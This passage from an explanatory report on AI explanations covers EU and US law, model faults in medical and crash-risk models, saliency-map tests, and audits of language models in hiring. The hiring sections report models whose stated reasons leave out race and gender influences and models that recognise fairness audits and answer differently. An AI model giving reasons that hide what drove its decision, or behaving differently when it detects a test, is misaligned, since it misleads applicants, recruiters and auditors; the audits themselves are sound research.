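A resume-ranking tool falls within Annex III. Developers can exempt some Annex III systems from high-risk status, for example if the system performs only a "narrow procedural task". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would not let a tool that scores or ranks people use that exemption. A system that profiles people, for instance by predicting how well they would perform a job, cannot use it either. Software that only converts resumes into a standard layout might qualify. Kowalski points out that keeping a recruiter in charge of the final choice does not change the classification.

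Most cancer-detection software falls outside the Article 86 right to an explanation, because it is high-risk as a medical device under Annex I. A patient whose melanoma the software labeled benign could not use Article 86 to ask the hospital why. Article 86 could still apply to a medical system that also performs a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission gives the example of software that films patients walking, infers signs of disease from their gait and sorts them into groups. That counts as biometric categorization, which is an Annex III use.

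Road-traffic safety components are high-risk but expressly excluded from the right to an explanation under Article 86. A European version of Tennessee's crash map might not even be high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines leave out systems that only inform or optimize, such as a platform that analyzes traffic flow without changing how the traffic is managed. However, the Omnibus has since defined a safety function as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and a patrol force would find it hard to deny that its crash map has that purpose. The final guidelines, expected by the end of 2026, may settle whether such a map is high-risk. That will affect what the developer must tell the patrol, but it won't give drivers a right to an explanation under Article 86.

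The starting date of Article 86 is harder to work out. Most of the act has applied since August 2, 2026, and the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading a rejected applicant can already use it. But the transitional rule for older systems, which EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, covers the whole regulation except its prohibitions. Every hiring tool now in use went on the market before December 2027, so under this rule Article 86 seems to have nothing to apply to until then.

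Even after that date, the employer's answer may disappoint the applicant. Suppose the software ranked her ninth and the recruiter read only the first five resumes. Telling her so would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear from the article whether the employer must also explain why the software ranked her ninth. If so, the employer will need that information from the vendor, which is one reason Article 13 matters to applicants as well as employers.

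### The data-protection right and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Europeans have an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the organization responsible for the decision has to provide it. For years, lawyers disagreed about how much the organization had to reveal.

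The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the duty to explain automated credit assessments in February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, better known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* after the credit-scoring company involved. According to the judgment, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment of her credit. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by not explaining the assessment, and the court enforcing that decision asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

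The judges held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested a company could meet the standard by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

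That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation. An applicant might learn which parts of her job history the tool used and what would have moved her up the ranking. A list of SHAP values would fit the judgment less well because, as the crash example showed, a reader cannot work out from an input's share of a prediction what changing that input would do.

The word "actually" also means that an explanation must be faithful to the method used. This is a problem for companies that rely on post-hoc explanations, given Rudin's objection to them. The judges did not say how closely an explanation must match the method.

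Trade secrecy alone does not justify refusing to explain the logic, though vendors often cite it. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the ruling provides for a private review in which the company gives the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority. That body weighs the secret against the person's right and decides how much to release.

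The main limit of this right is that it covers only fully automated decisions. An employer can avoid this obligation if a recruiter actually assesses each application, but probably not if the recruiter approves the ranking without reading it. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's ranking of job applicants, because employment also involves a contract, although both cases were about credit.

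Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation, and according to an opinion published by AlgoSoc, it matters only when the GDPR gives no such right. The GDPR would cover a fully automated rejection, and Article 86 would cover a rejection by a recruiter who used the ranking as one consideration.

The GDPR may also help some patients whom Article 86 does not cover. If an EU hospital discharged people on a model's benign label without a clinician looking at the lesion, as the English skin pathway permits, the discharge would very likely count as an automated decision with serious effects. A patient could then ask about the logic involved. This right would probably not apply if a dermatologist made the decision. Nobody has such a right over a crash map that assesses roads and hours rather than identifiable drivers.

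These rules may change. The European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR in August 2026, according to Kowalski.

### The American test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include much medical software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The current version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated January 29, 2026, interprets the exemption.

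To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not acquire, process or analyze medical images or certain other signals and patterns. It must display or analyze medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The last criterion concerns explanation. In the statutory wording quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations for an individual patient.

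According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that for this purpose the software or its labeling identify the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Software that suggests a follow-up schedule after a melanoma diagnosis could meet the test by citing the clinical guideline and showing which entries in the patient's record it used. The doctor could then compare the suggested schedule with the guideline. This resembles the verification that Fok and Weld want from an explanation, though a description of how an algorithm was validated doesn't by itself let a doctor check a particular recommendation.

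The FDA also considers how much time the doctor has. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency now treats urgency as part of the independent-review test, because a doctor making a time-critical decision may have no time to review the software's recommendation. The agency has not defined "time-critical", so developers of emergency software have to guess whether the term covers their products. An outpatient mole check would rarely be time-critical.

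Software that reads mammograms or photographs of moles fails the first criterion, which the CITI Program, a training provider, calls a "bright line". Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so no explanation from the developer can make up for this failure. The developer generally needs the FDA's permission to sell the software, and that permission depends on evidence about safety and performance.

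The exemption therefore encourages developers to explain the recommendations whose basis a clinician can most easily check anyway. A developer of image-reading software gains nothing under this rule by adding a heat map. The explanation is for the clinician, and neither the criteria nor the guidance gives the patient a right to receive it.

### American rules for hiring tools

New York City was early to regulate hiring software. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer using an automated hiring tool to have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary. The employer must also tell candidates in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

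The audit compares outcomes for groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also does not entitle a rejected applicant to the reasons for her score.

Few employers appear to comply openly. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment and lets each employer decide whether its tool does.

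In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody told them the employer used it.

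Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has also required employers to tell applicants and employees when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions, and has barred them from using it in a way that has a discriminatory effect. An older Illinois law on video interviews goes further and makes employers explain beforehand how the AI works and what general characteristics it assesses, but it doesn't cover the ranking of written resumes.

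Colorado's 2024 AI act came closest to the European right to an explanation. As the act stood at the end of 2025, an employer that used a high-risk system to help reject an applicant would have to state the principal reasons, how much the system contributed and what kinds of data it used. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, and a person would review the appeal where feasible. Legislators had postponed the act's effective date from February to June 30, 2026, and were considering further changes, so employers should check the 2026 legislation before relying on these terms.

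Two lawsuits test whether older laws apply to software vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him on grounds including age. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The ruling was preliminary, and the judge did not find that the software discriminates. The case does not depend on a right to an explanation, but the plaintiffs may obtain evidence about how the software works.

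The suit against Eightfold, filed in California in January 2026, is more directly about disclosure. The applicants argue that the company's assessments are consumer reports, like those from a credit agency. If a court agreed, employers would have to give applicants a copy of the report before using it to reject them, and applicants could dispute mistakes. They would see what the company had recorded about them, but not necessarily how it turned those records into a score. Eightfold has denied the allegations.

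### Explanations that satisfy the law without helping

| Rule | Who explains | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Developer | Organization using the system and its staff | How to interpret and oversee the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organization using the system | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organization responsible for the automated decision | Person affected | The procedure and principles applied to their data |
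| FDA exemption | Software developer | Health professional | The basis for a recommendation |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer | Candidates and the public | Use of the tool, traits assessed, outcomes by group |
| Illinois, 2026 rule | Employer | Applicants and employees | That the employer uses AI |
| Colorado's act, as of late 2025 | Employer | Rejected applicant | Principal reasons for the decision |

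None of these rules requires anyone to show that people decide better with an explanation than without one. New York City and Illinois require disclosure. The FDA asks whether the software is intended to let a clinician review the basis of a recommendation, so software could pass even if busy doctors seldom did so. The European rights and Colorado's act require intelligible reasons, and under the GDPR those reasons must also match what the company did.

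Article 14 comes closest to requiring that explanations benefit users, because it calls for effective oversight and mentions over-reliance. A regulator could read it as requiring developers to measure users' accuracy with and without the explanation, both when the advice is right (*a*) and when it is wrong (*r*). But the article does not specify such an experiment, and a developer might try to comply by providing training material and a warning about automation bias. Device regulators require evidence of performance, but a developer can show that a skin model detects melanoma without showing that its heat map helps dermatologists notice the model's mistakes.

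Reasons that applicants can contest have some value even if recruiters' average accuracy stays the same, so better decisions would be the wrong test for explanations given to applicants. The lack of a requirement that explanations improve decisions matters more when they are given to clinicians and recruiters. A persuasive explanation could lead them to follow wrong advice more often and still comply with every rule in the table.

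## Faults found inside models, and tests of whether explanations are true to them

Researchers can look for faults in a model before any doctor or recruiter relies on it. They can read an interpretable model directly. With an opaque one, they can change the input and record how the prediction changes. They can also apply an explanation method, but then they must check whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

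### A readable rule about asthma

The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk became well known in 2015 as an argument for interpretable models. The researchers had trained several kinds of model on the same sort of patient records. Neural networks predicted deaths most accurately. A less accurate method produced if-then rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death. A doctor would see that this rule was absurd, but the accuracy figures had not revealed the problem. The researchers judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, a formula with one readable weight for each input.

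Nobody showed that the neural networks had the same fault. Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher, reasons in his lecture slides that they "probably" did, because the rules contained it. He also asks what other bad patterns the rules might have missed. The researchers could have checked for the asthma pattern by switching the asthma entry on and off in a few hundred records and comparing the network's predictions, but they could not have run such a check for a pattern nobody had thought of.

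The plan was to treat low-risk patients as outpatients, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk. Asthmatics might then have lost the intensive treatment that kept their risk low.

In later slides, Caruana (2022) describes an interpretable model of pneumonia risk that adds up a separate curve for each input. The model also linked histories of chest pain and heart disease to lower risk. Caruana warns readers about sudden jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human habits or policies. A jump at age 80, for example, might mean that doctors start treating patients differently at that age. He considers the unrepaired model good for a health insurer but unsafe for choosing treatments. So even someone who fully understands a model must know its purpose before calling a pattern a fault.

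### Ink on the skin and markers on X-rays

Surgeons often draw on the skin around a lesion before they remove it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a 2021 paper, describes an earlier classifier for telling harmless moles from melanomas. The classifier rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when there was ink beside them, and its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, dropped significantly. Researchers can find this kind of fault without an explanation method by comparing a classifier's ratings with and without ink.

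The 2021 paper's own classifier instead distinguished melanomas that had grown into deeper skin from those that had not. Its developers left photographs with surgical markings in the data. They thought ink would matter less because every lesion in the data needed removal anyway, but they acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors outline thick melanomas more often. In that case, the classifier could partly estimate a melanoma's depth from the ink. A clinic can avoid the problem by photographing lesions before marking them.

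DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a related shortcut in models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays. Developers had often taken their Covid images from one source and their other images from another, so a model could score well by recognizing where an image came from. The models did well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. Only after this ordinary testing had revealed a fault did heat maps help identify its cause, by highlighting areas outside the lungs, including the lettered markers that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray.

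### Clips and electrodes in cancer-risk models

Most of the faults found by 2021 were in research models that hospitals did not widely use. In 2026, researchers examined two prominent models that estimate a patient's future risk of cancer.

Mirai estimates from a mammogram how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer within one to five years. In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that recur across many patients, which a heat map of a single image cannot show. They cut mammograms from a collection of 47,174 patients into small squares and ran the squares through the part of Mirai that turns images into numbers. They then grouped squares with similar numbers and fitted a formula linking each group to the risk of cancer within five years.

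Several of the groups linked to higher risk make medical sense, such as dense tissue and scattered specks of calcium. Two others consist mainly of squares showing skin markers or biopsy clips, the tiny metal tags that doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample. A clip means that a doctor once found something worth testing, so it may be a useful predictor, but a radiologist who already knows about the biopsy could count the biopsy twice.

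Jia and colleagues did not remove any clips to see whether Mirai's score fell. They also used their own formula rather than the last step of Mirai's calculation. Their result is a reason for Mirai's developers to test for a shortcut, but it does not prove that Mirai uses one.

Sybil estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image of the chest. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) tested it by using an image generator to replace nodules, the small lumps that radiologists look for, with healthy-looking tissue and running Sybil again. If a scan had several nodules, they tried removing every combination and used the Shapley calculation to divide the change in Sybil's output among the nodules. In an ordinary SHAP explanation, it is often unclear what leaving out an input means. Here it means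 that the patient does not have that nodule, and the edited scan still looks real.

They also edited regions without nodules, which they chose using Sybil's attention map, a record of the regions the model weights most heavily. In the scan of one patient without cancer, two heart-monitoring electrodes on the chest accounted for half of the predicted risk. In another scan, the most influential region contained what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that Sybil associates electrodes with critical illness. They consider such errors serious enough to make deployment unacceptable.

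Some of Sybil's correct predictions also had poor grounds. Sybil correctly gave one patient with cancer a high score, but the cancerous nodules contributed almost nothing to it. An accuracy test would count that prediction as a success. In one of the two scan collections, nodules contributed little to the scores of many patients with confirmed cancer.

To find blind spots, Sobieski and colleagues inserted each of 20 nodules into scans of 12 patients, at about 900 positions per patient. Sybil responded more strongly to nodules in the upper parts of the lungs, as expected, since nodules there are more often cancerous. But its response to malignant nodules weakened toward the edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually begins. The effect differed greatly between nodules, and distance from the edge alone explained only about 7% of the variation in Sybil's response. Researchers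 cannot tell from individual scans how often electrodes would change a patient's care, but the tests with inserted nodules found a weakness that recurs across patients.

### Tests of heat maps

A heat map that covers a tumor looks convincing whether or not the model used the tumor. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple way to detect some unfaithful maps. The researcher makes a heat map of a photograph using the trained model. She then replaces the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers, makes a second map of the same photograph and compares the two. She repeats this, working backward and randomizing one more layer each time, until no learned weights remain.

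After researchers scramble a model's upper layers, a faithful map should change a great deal, because the calculation it is supposed to describe no longer exists. Some popular methods failed this test, producing maps that still traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge-detecting filter would. Applied to a mole, such a method would highlight the ragged border regardless of what the model had learned, and a dermatologist would probably find the result persuasive.

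Other methods passed, but passing proves only that the map depends on the weights. A map could change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong part of the photograph.

Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heat maps with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. One common measure for this is

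$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area inside both the outline and the highlighted region}}{\text{area inside either of them}}$$

If the outline covers 100 pixels, the highlighted region covers 150 and they share 50, the overlap is 50 divided by the 200 pixels they cover together, or 0.25. A cruder measure is whether the hottest point of the map falls inside the outline. Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods, and all located disease less well than radiologists did. The gap between the best method and the radiologists was largest for small areas and complicated shapes.

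This comparison measures agreement with experts, not faithfulness to the model. Suppose a model recognizes Covid-19 from the lettered marker in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful heat map would highlight the marker and score zero, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the lungs would score well. A low score can mean either that the explanation is bad or that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Agreement with experts does matter if a radiologist will use the map to find a tumor, regardless of how the model made its prediction.

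Researchers can also apply several explanation methods to the same prediction. Disagreement between their results is a warning, but hard to interpret because the methods may measure different things. The invented crash model predicted a risk of 2% on a dry day, 3% on a dry night, 4% on a rainy day and 9% on a rainy night. Here are three ways to explain the 9%, in percentage points.

| Method | Night | Rain | Sum |
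|---|---|---|---|
| Add one input to a dry day | 3 − 2 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 |
| Remove one input from a rainy night | 9 − 4 = 5 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 11 |
| Shapley shares | 3 | 4 | 7 |

All three rows describe the model accurately, even though night gets 1 point in the first and 5 in the second. A reader who saw only those two might suspect that one was a mistake. Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee that they are accurate, because they may share the same weakness.

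Editing the image, as Sobieski and colleagues did, gives more direct evidence, but only if the edit removes the nodule without adding something else that the model reacts to. In one of their checks, two radiologists tried to tell real lung tissue from edited tissue in 40 small blocks, half of them edited, and were right 57% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Repeating the edits five times gave nearly the same contributions. Edits to randomly chosen parts of the lung hardly changed the score, so Sybil was not reacting to just any alteration.

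They also checked whether the contributions could reproduce Sybil's output. A scan with five nodules has 2⁵ = 32 versions, from all nodules present to none. The fit over all the versions is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \left(v(S)-\hat v(S)\right)^2}{\sum_S \left(v(S)-\bar v\right)^2}$$

where *v(S)* is Sybil's output when only the nodules in group *S* remain, *v̂(S)* is the output one would expect from the contributions, and *v̄* is Sybil's average output over all versions. A value of 1 means that the contributions reproduce every output exactly. For most scans, simply adding up the individual nodules' contributions gave a value close to 1. Allowing for interactions between pairs of nodules corrected nearly all the rest. The remaining failures were mostly scans with unusually large nodules, which the image generator could not replace well.

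In the example of the rulers and ragged-edged moles, a good fit was weak evidence because the two always appeared together. Sobieski and colleagues avoided that problem by removing nodules separately. Their method does not show whether Sybil responds to a nodule's size, density, ragged border or something else.

### Names on resumes

In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an internal hiring tool that marked down resumes containing the word "women's". *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) credits the case with prompting much of the later interest in preventing harm from biased systems. Outsiders never had a chance to test Amazon's tool, but language models are easier to study because researchers can test them on as many invented applicants as they like.

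In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a method economists use to detect discrimination by employers. They created pairs of applicants with the same education and work history but different names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. They gave 14 language models one applicant at a time, with a real job posting, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to arrange a phone interview.

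Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. Its acceptance rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White applicants, or (953 − 443)/24,024. A large field experiment with 108 American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. Later models did not show this pattern.

| Model | Release | White acceptance rate minus Black acceptance rate, in percentage points |
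|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favored White applicants. Nine favored Black applicants, though two of those gaps could be due to chance given how many models Gao and colleagues tested. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text may explain the reversal, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained.

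Other audits differ on which groups models favor. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes one in which models gave worse advice to people whose names suggested they were women or from racial minorities. In another, which used 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favored names typical of White women.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask the question. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. Before collecting the data, they planned 36 comparisons between White applicants and other groups. None showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

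The models always gave equal ranks to applications that differed in only one detail, whether the name, a hobby or a neighborhood. When the models were asked openly what such a request was for, their answers named a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. An employer who tests a ranking tool with copies of one resume could therefore get perfect ties and learn little about how it ranks real applicants.

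Vohra and Ravikiran got around this by having the models rank applications of different quality and rotating the names among them. The models' output mentioned a possible fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time. Being listed first raised an applicant by an average of 0.11 places in a ranking of four. That was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the difference could be due to chance. An auditor can detect this order effect by shuffling the list, again without asking for an explanation.

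To check that their audit could detect discrimination, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial differences to some rankings. The audit recovered large differences well but could not reliably detect the smallest. In hiring, further tests ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places in the rankings. The five models may still treat people differently by amounts too small for the audit to detect, or when a resume reveals race through something other than a name.

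### Stated reasons that leave out race and gender

A recruiter may take a language model's stated reason for a hiring decision as a report of how the model decided. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such reasons disclose the influence of race and gender. They changed the names on real resumes from information technology workers to suggest a Black or White man or woman, then asked several models whether to interview each candidate. Every request included an instruction not to discriminate.

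With a short, simple request, the models showed almost no bias. Gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In yes-or-no answers using details of Meta, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. Averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate, the largest gap in interview rates was about 12 points, but some combinations of model, added details and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points. Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

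Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta example. It came back when Karvonen and Marks added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They then searched the written reasons for references to race or gender, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none.

The researchers also examined a setting where Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black applicants and women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision on 63 resumes changed when the name signaled a different race or gender. The model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these 63 cases. With a sample this small, the true rate of acknowledgment could still be as high as about 5%.

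A changed decision on a single resume doesn't prove that race or gender caused it. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer against the general trend in 443 of Gao and colleagues' pairs, which suggests that even a harmless change of wording can change a close decision. The evidence of bias comes from the imbalance across many resumes. Karvonen and Marks added a second kind of evidence by altering four open models internally. They found the patterns in each model's internal numbers that differed between Black and White applicants, or between men and women, and set those patterns to the midpoint for every applicant. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, which is hard to explain unless information about race and gender had been affecting the decisions.

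Removing names from resumes would not prevent racial bias. Karvonen and Marks mentioned an alumni group on otherwise anonymous resumes and found that models favored applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a test of nine models in which the prose of anonymized resumes still revealed applicants' demographic identity. A written reason based on a college or a hobby may therefore conceal the influence of race.

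Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that a model leaves out of its stated reasons. A language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, it produces two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons. If the feature shifts decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain, another language model checks the reasons in the cases where the decision changed. The researchers count an influence as unstated if the reasons cite it in at most 30% of those cases.

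They tried this on seven models released in 2025, using 1,336 pairings of a resume and a job description. Five models had an unstated preference for women, and five had one for names associated with Black Americans. Most of these preferences were 3 to 5 percentage points. The models also judged loan applications. In one example, adding a sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one answer and decided in the other that good credit outweighed them. Each reason looks sensible on its own, but neither mentions religion.

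Answers from Grok 4.1 Fast, made by xAI, disclosed more. They mentioned one feature related to race 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A mention alerts the reader to the feature but does not establish whether or how the model used it. Some of Grok's answers noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which may or may not have been true.

To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favor or penalize particular features, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret preferences and never classified an open one as secret. But it can find only influences that the first language model proposes, and the hiring test covered just one kind of job, in software engineering. The resume edits may also have changed more than intended, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed features for that reason.

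Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant demographic differences in newer models, which seems to conflict with these results. But they used minimal instructions, the condition in which Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias. It is unclear whether the newest models would show a gap if given a real employer's description and told to be selective. Asking for a reason may affect the result, so *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which examines bias in anonymized resumes, tests each setting with and without that request.

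An employer in Europe that passed a model's stated reason on to a rejected applicant could also have a legal problem. If the rejection was fully automated, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires the explanation to describe the method actually applied. A plausible paragraph about the applicant's lack of management experience would not meet that requirement if her name had influenced the decision.

### What a user sees

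The researchers could make comparisons that a user normally cannot. Karvonen and Marks could compare the decisions on several versions of each resume, while a recruiter sees one version and a reason that seems to fit it. Sobieski and colleagues used about 200,000 edited scans to find that Sybil responds less to malignant nodules near the edge of the lung. A radiologist with one scan and one risk score has no other results to compare them with.

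The researchers were also looking for faults and had time to follow up anything odd. If a heat map was red over an electrode, they would know what to edit next. A busy radiologist might draw the right conclusion from the same map, or she might ignore the electrode because she is looking for tumors. Only experiments in which clinicians see a biased model's heat maps can settle which is more likely. In hiring, people can miss even a strong bias, or notice it and go along with it. When Wilson and colleagues gave 528 people recommendations that favored one racial group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

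## Crash-risk models and the use made of their explanations

There are three kinds of road-safety models. Some estimate how many crashes a stretch of road will have in a year, which helps engineers decide where to rebuild. Others predict that a crash is likely within minutes or hours, as Tennessee's CRASH map does. A third kind estimates how badly people will be hurt if a crash happens.

Confusing a model of crash severity with a model of crash numbers can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a busy town road has 200 crashes a year, of which 0.5% are fatal, and a quiet rural road has 20, of which 5% are fatal. Each road has one fatal crash a year, but the severity model would rate a crash on the rural road as ten times as likely to be fatal, while the model of crash numbers would predict ten times as many crashes on the town road.

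### A readable formula for the number of crashes

For the number of crashes, engineers have long used an interpretable model called a safety performance function. A simple version is

$$N = e^{a} \times \text{traffic}^{\,b} \times \text{length}$$

where *N* is the expected number of crashes per year, traffic is the average number of vehicles per day, and length is in miles. Engineers estimate *a* and *b* from past crashes on similar roads.

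With invented values of *a* = −7 and *b* = 0.8, the estimate for a two-mile road carrying 10,000 vehicles a day is 0.000912 × 1,585 × 2, or about 2.9 crashes a year. If traffic doubles, the estimate rises by 74% to about 5.0, so the risk per vehicle falls by 13%. An engineer can check this with a calculator. A road that has eight crashes a year when the formula predicts three is probably worth inspecting.

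### Four studies of crash severity

Researchers who apply SHAP to crash data often predict severity, usually with opaque models that combine many decision trees. *Improving road safety* (Le, 2025) used 106,004 crashes recorded by British police in 2022 to predict whether the injuries would be slight, serious or fatal. *Studying Traffic Accidents Utilizing a Machine Learning Approach* (Alheyasat, 2026) used Jordan's national crash records from 2018 to 2022 to predict whether anyone would die.

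*Predicting Injury Severity in Vehicle-Non-Motorist Crashes*, a preprint by Anowar, analyzes 12,563 Florida crashes that each involved one motor vehicle and one pedestrian or cyclist. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Municipal Road Safety* (Theodoraki, Koliou and Yannis, 2026) uses the smallest dataset, with 119 records covering the municipalities of Athens from 2016 to 2020.

| Study | Model | Score | Leading factors |
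|---|---|---|---|
| Le | LightGBM | 76.5% accuracy | Police attendance, number of vehicles, speed limit |
| Alheyasat | Random forest and XGBoost | About 96% accuracy | Vehicle type, type of collision |
| Anowar | LightGBM | 85.5% accuracy (severe or not) | Age of the pedestrian or cyclist, violations, lighting, road type |
| Theodoraki and colleagues | XGBoost | *R*² of 0.30 | Longitude, average deaths, average crashes |

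The lists of factors have little in common, partly because SHAP can rank only the inputs a model receives. Le's data, for example, included nothing about the drivers' behavior or the make of the vehicles. The ranking also depends on the method. Before using SHAP, Le ranked 16 inputs with a random forest, which put the road number first and police attendance 11th. A road number is only a label, like the 40 in "A40", so changing it would not make a road safer.

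The evidence for the Athens ranking is especially weak. The test set was a fifth of 119 records, or about 24, so the score could change a good deal with a different split. The model also predicted severity partly from average deaths, which is itself close to a measure of severity.

### Accuracy when deaths are rare

An accuracy of 96% sounds impressive, but most crashes kill nobody. Suppose a model judges 10,000 crashes, of which 40 are fatal.

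| | Predicted fatal | Predicted non-fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 20 | 20 |
| Non-fatal | 380 | 9,580 |

The model classifies 20 + 9,580 = 9,600 crashes correctly, an accuracy of 96%. But it misses half the fatal ones, and only 20 of its 400 warnings, or 5%, are correct. A model that found none of the fatal crashes and gave 360 false warnings would have the same accuracy, as would one that found all 40 and gave 400 false warnings. Always predicting "non-fatal" would be more accurate than any of these models, at 99.6%.

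The invented death rate is close to Jordan's. Alheyasat reports 589 deaths in 160,000 crashes in 2021, so at least 99.6% of that year's crashes killed nobody. An accuracy of about 96% therefore does not show that either of Alheyasat's models is useful. Alheyasat acknowledges that the models differed on measures focused on fatal crashes in ways that were not visible in their overall accuracy.

Le published the full table of right and wrong predictions for the test data. LightGBM identified two of the 343 fatal crashes and 82 of the 4,661 serious ones. It classified 16,194 of all 21,201 crashes correctly, three fewer than if it had predicted "slight" every time.

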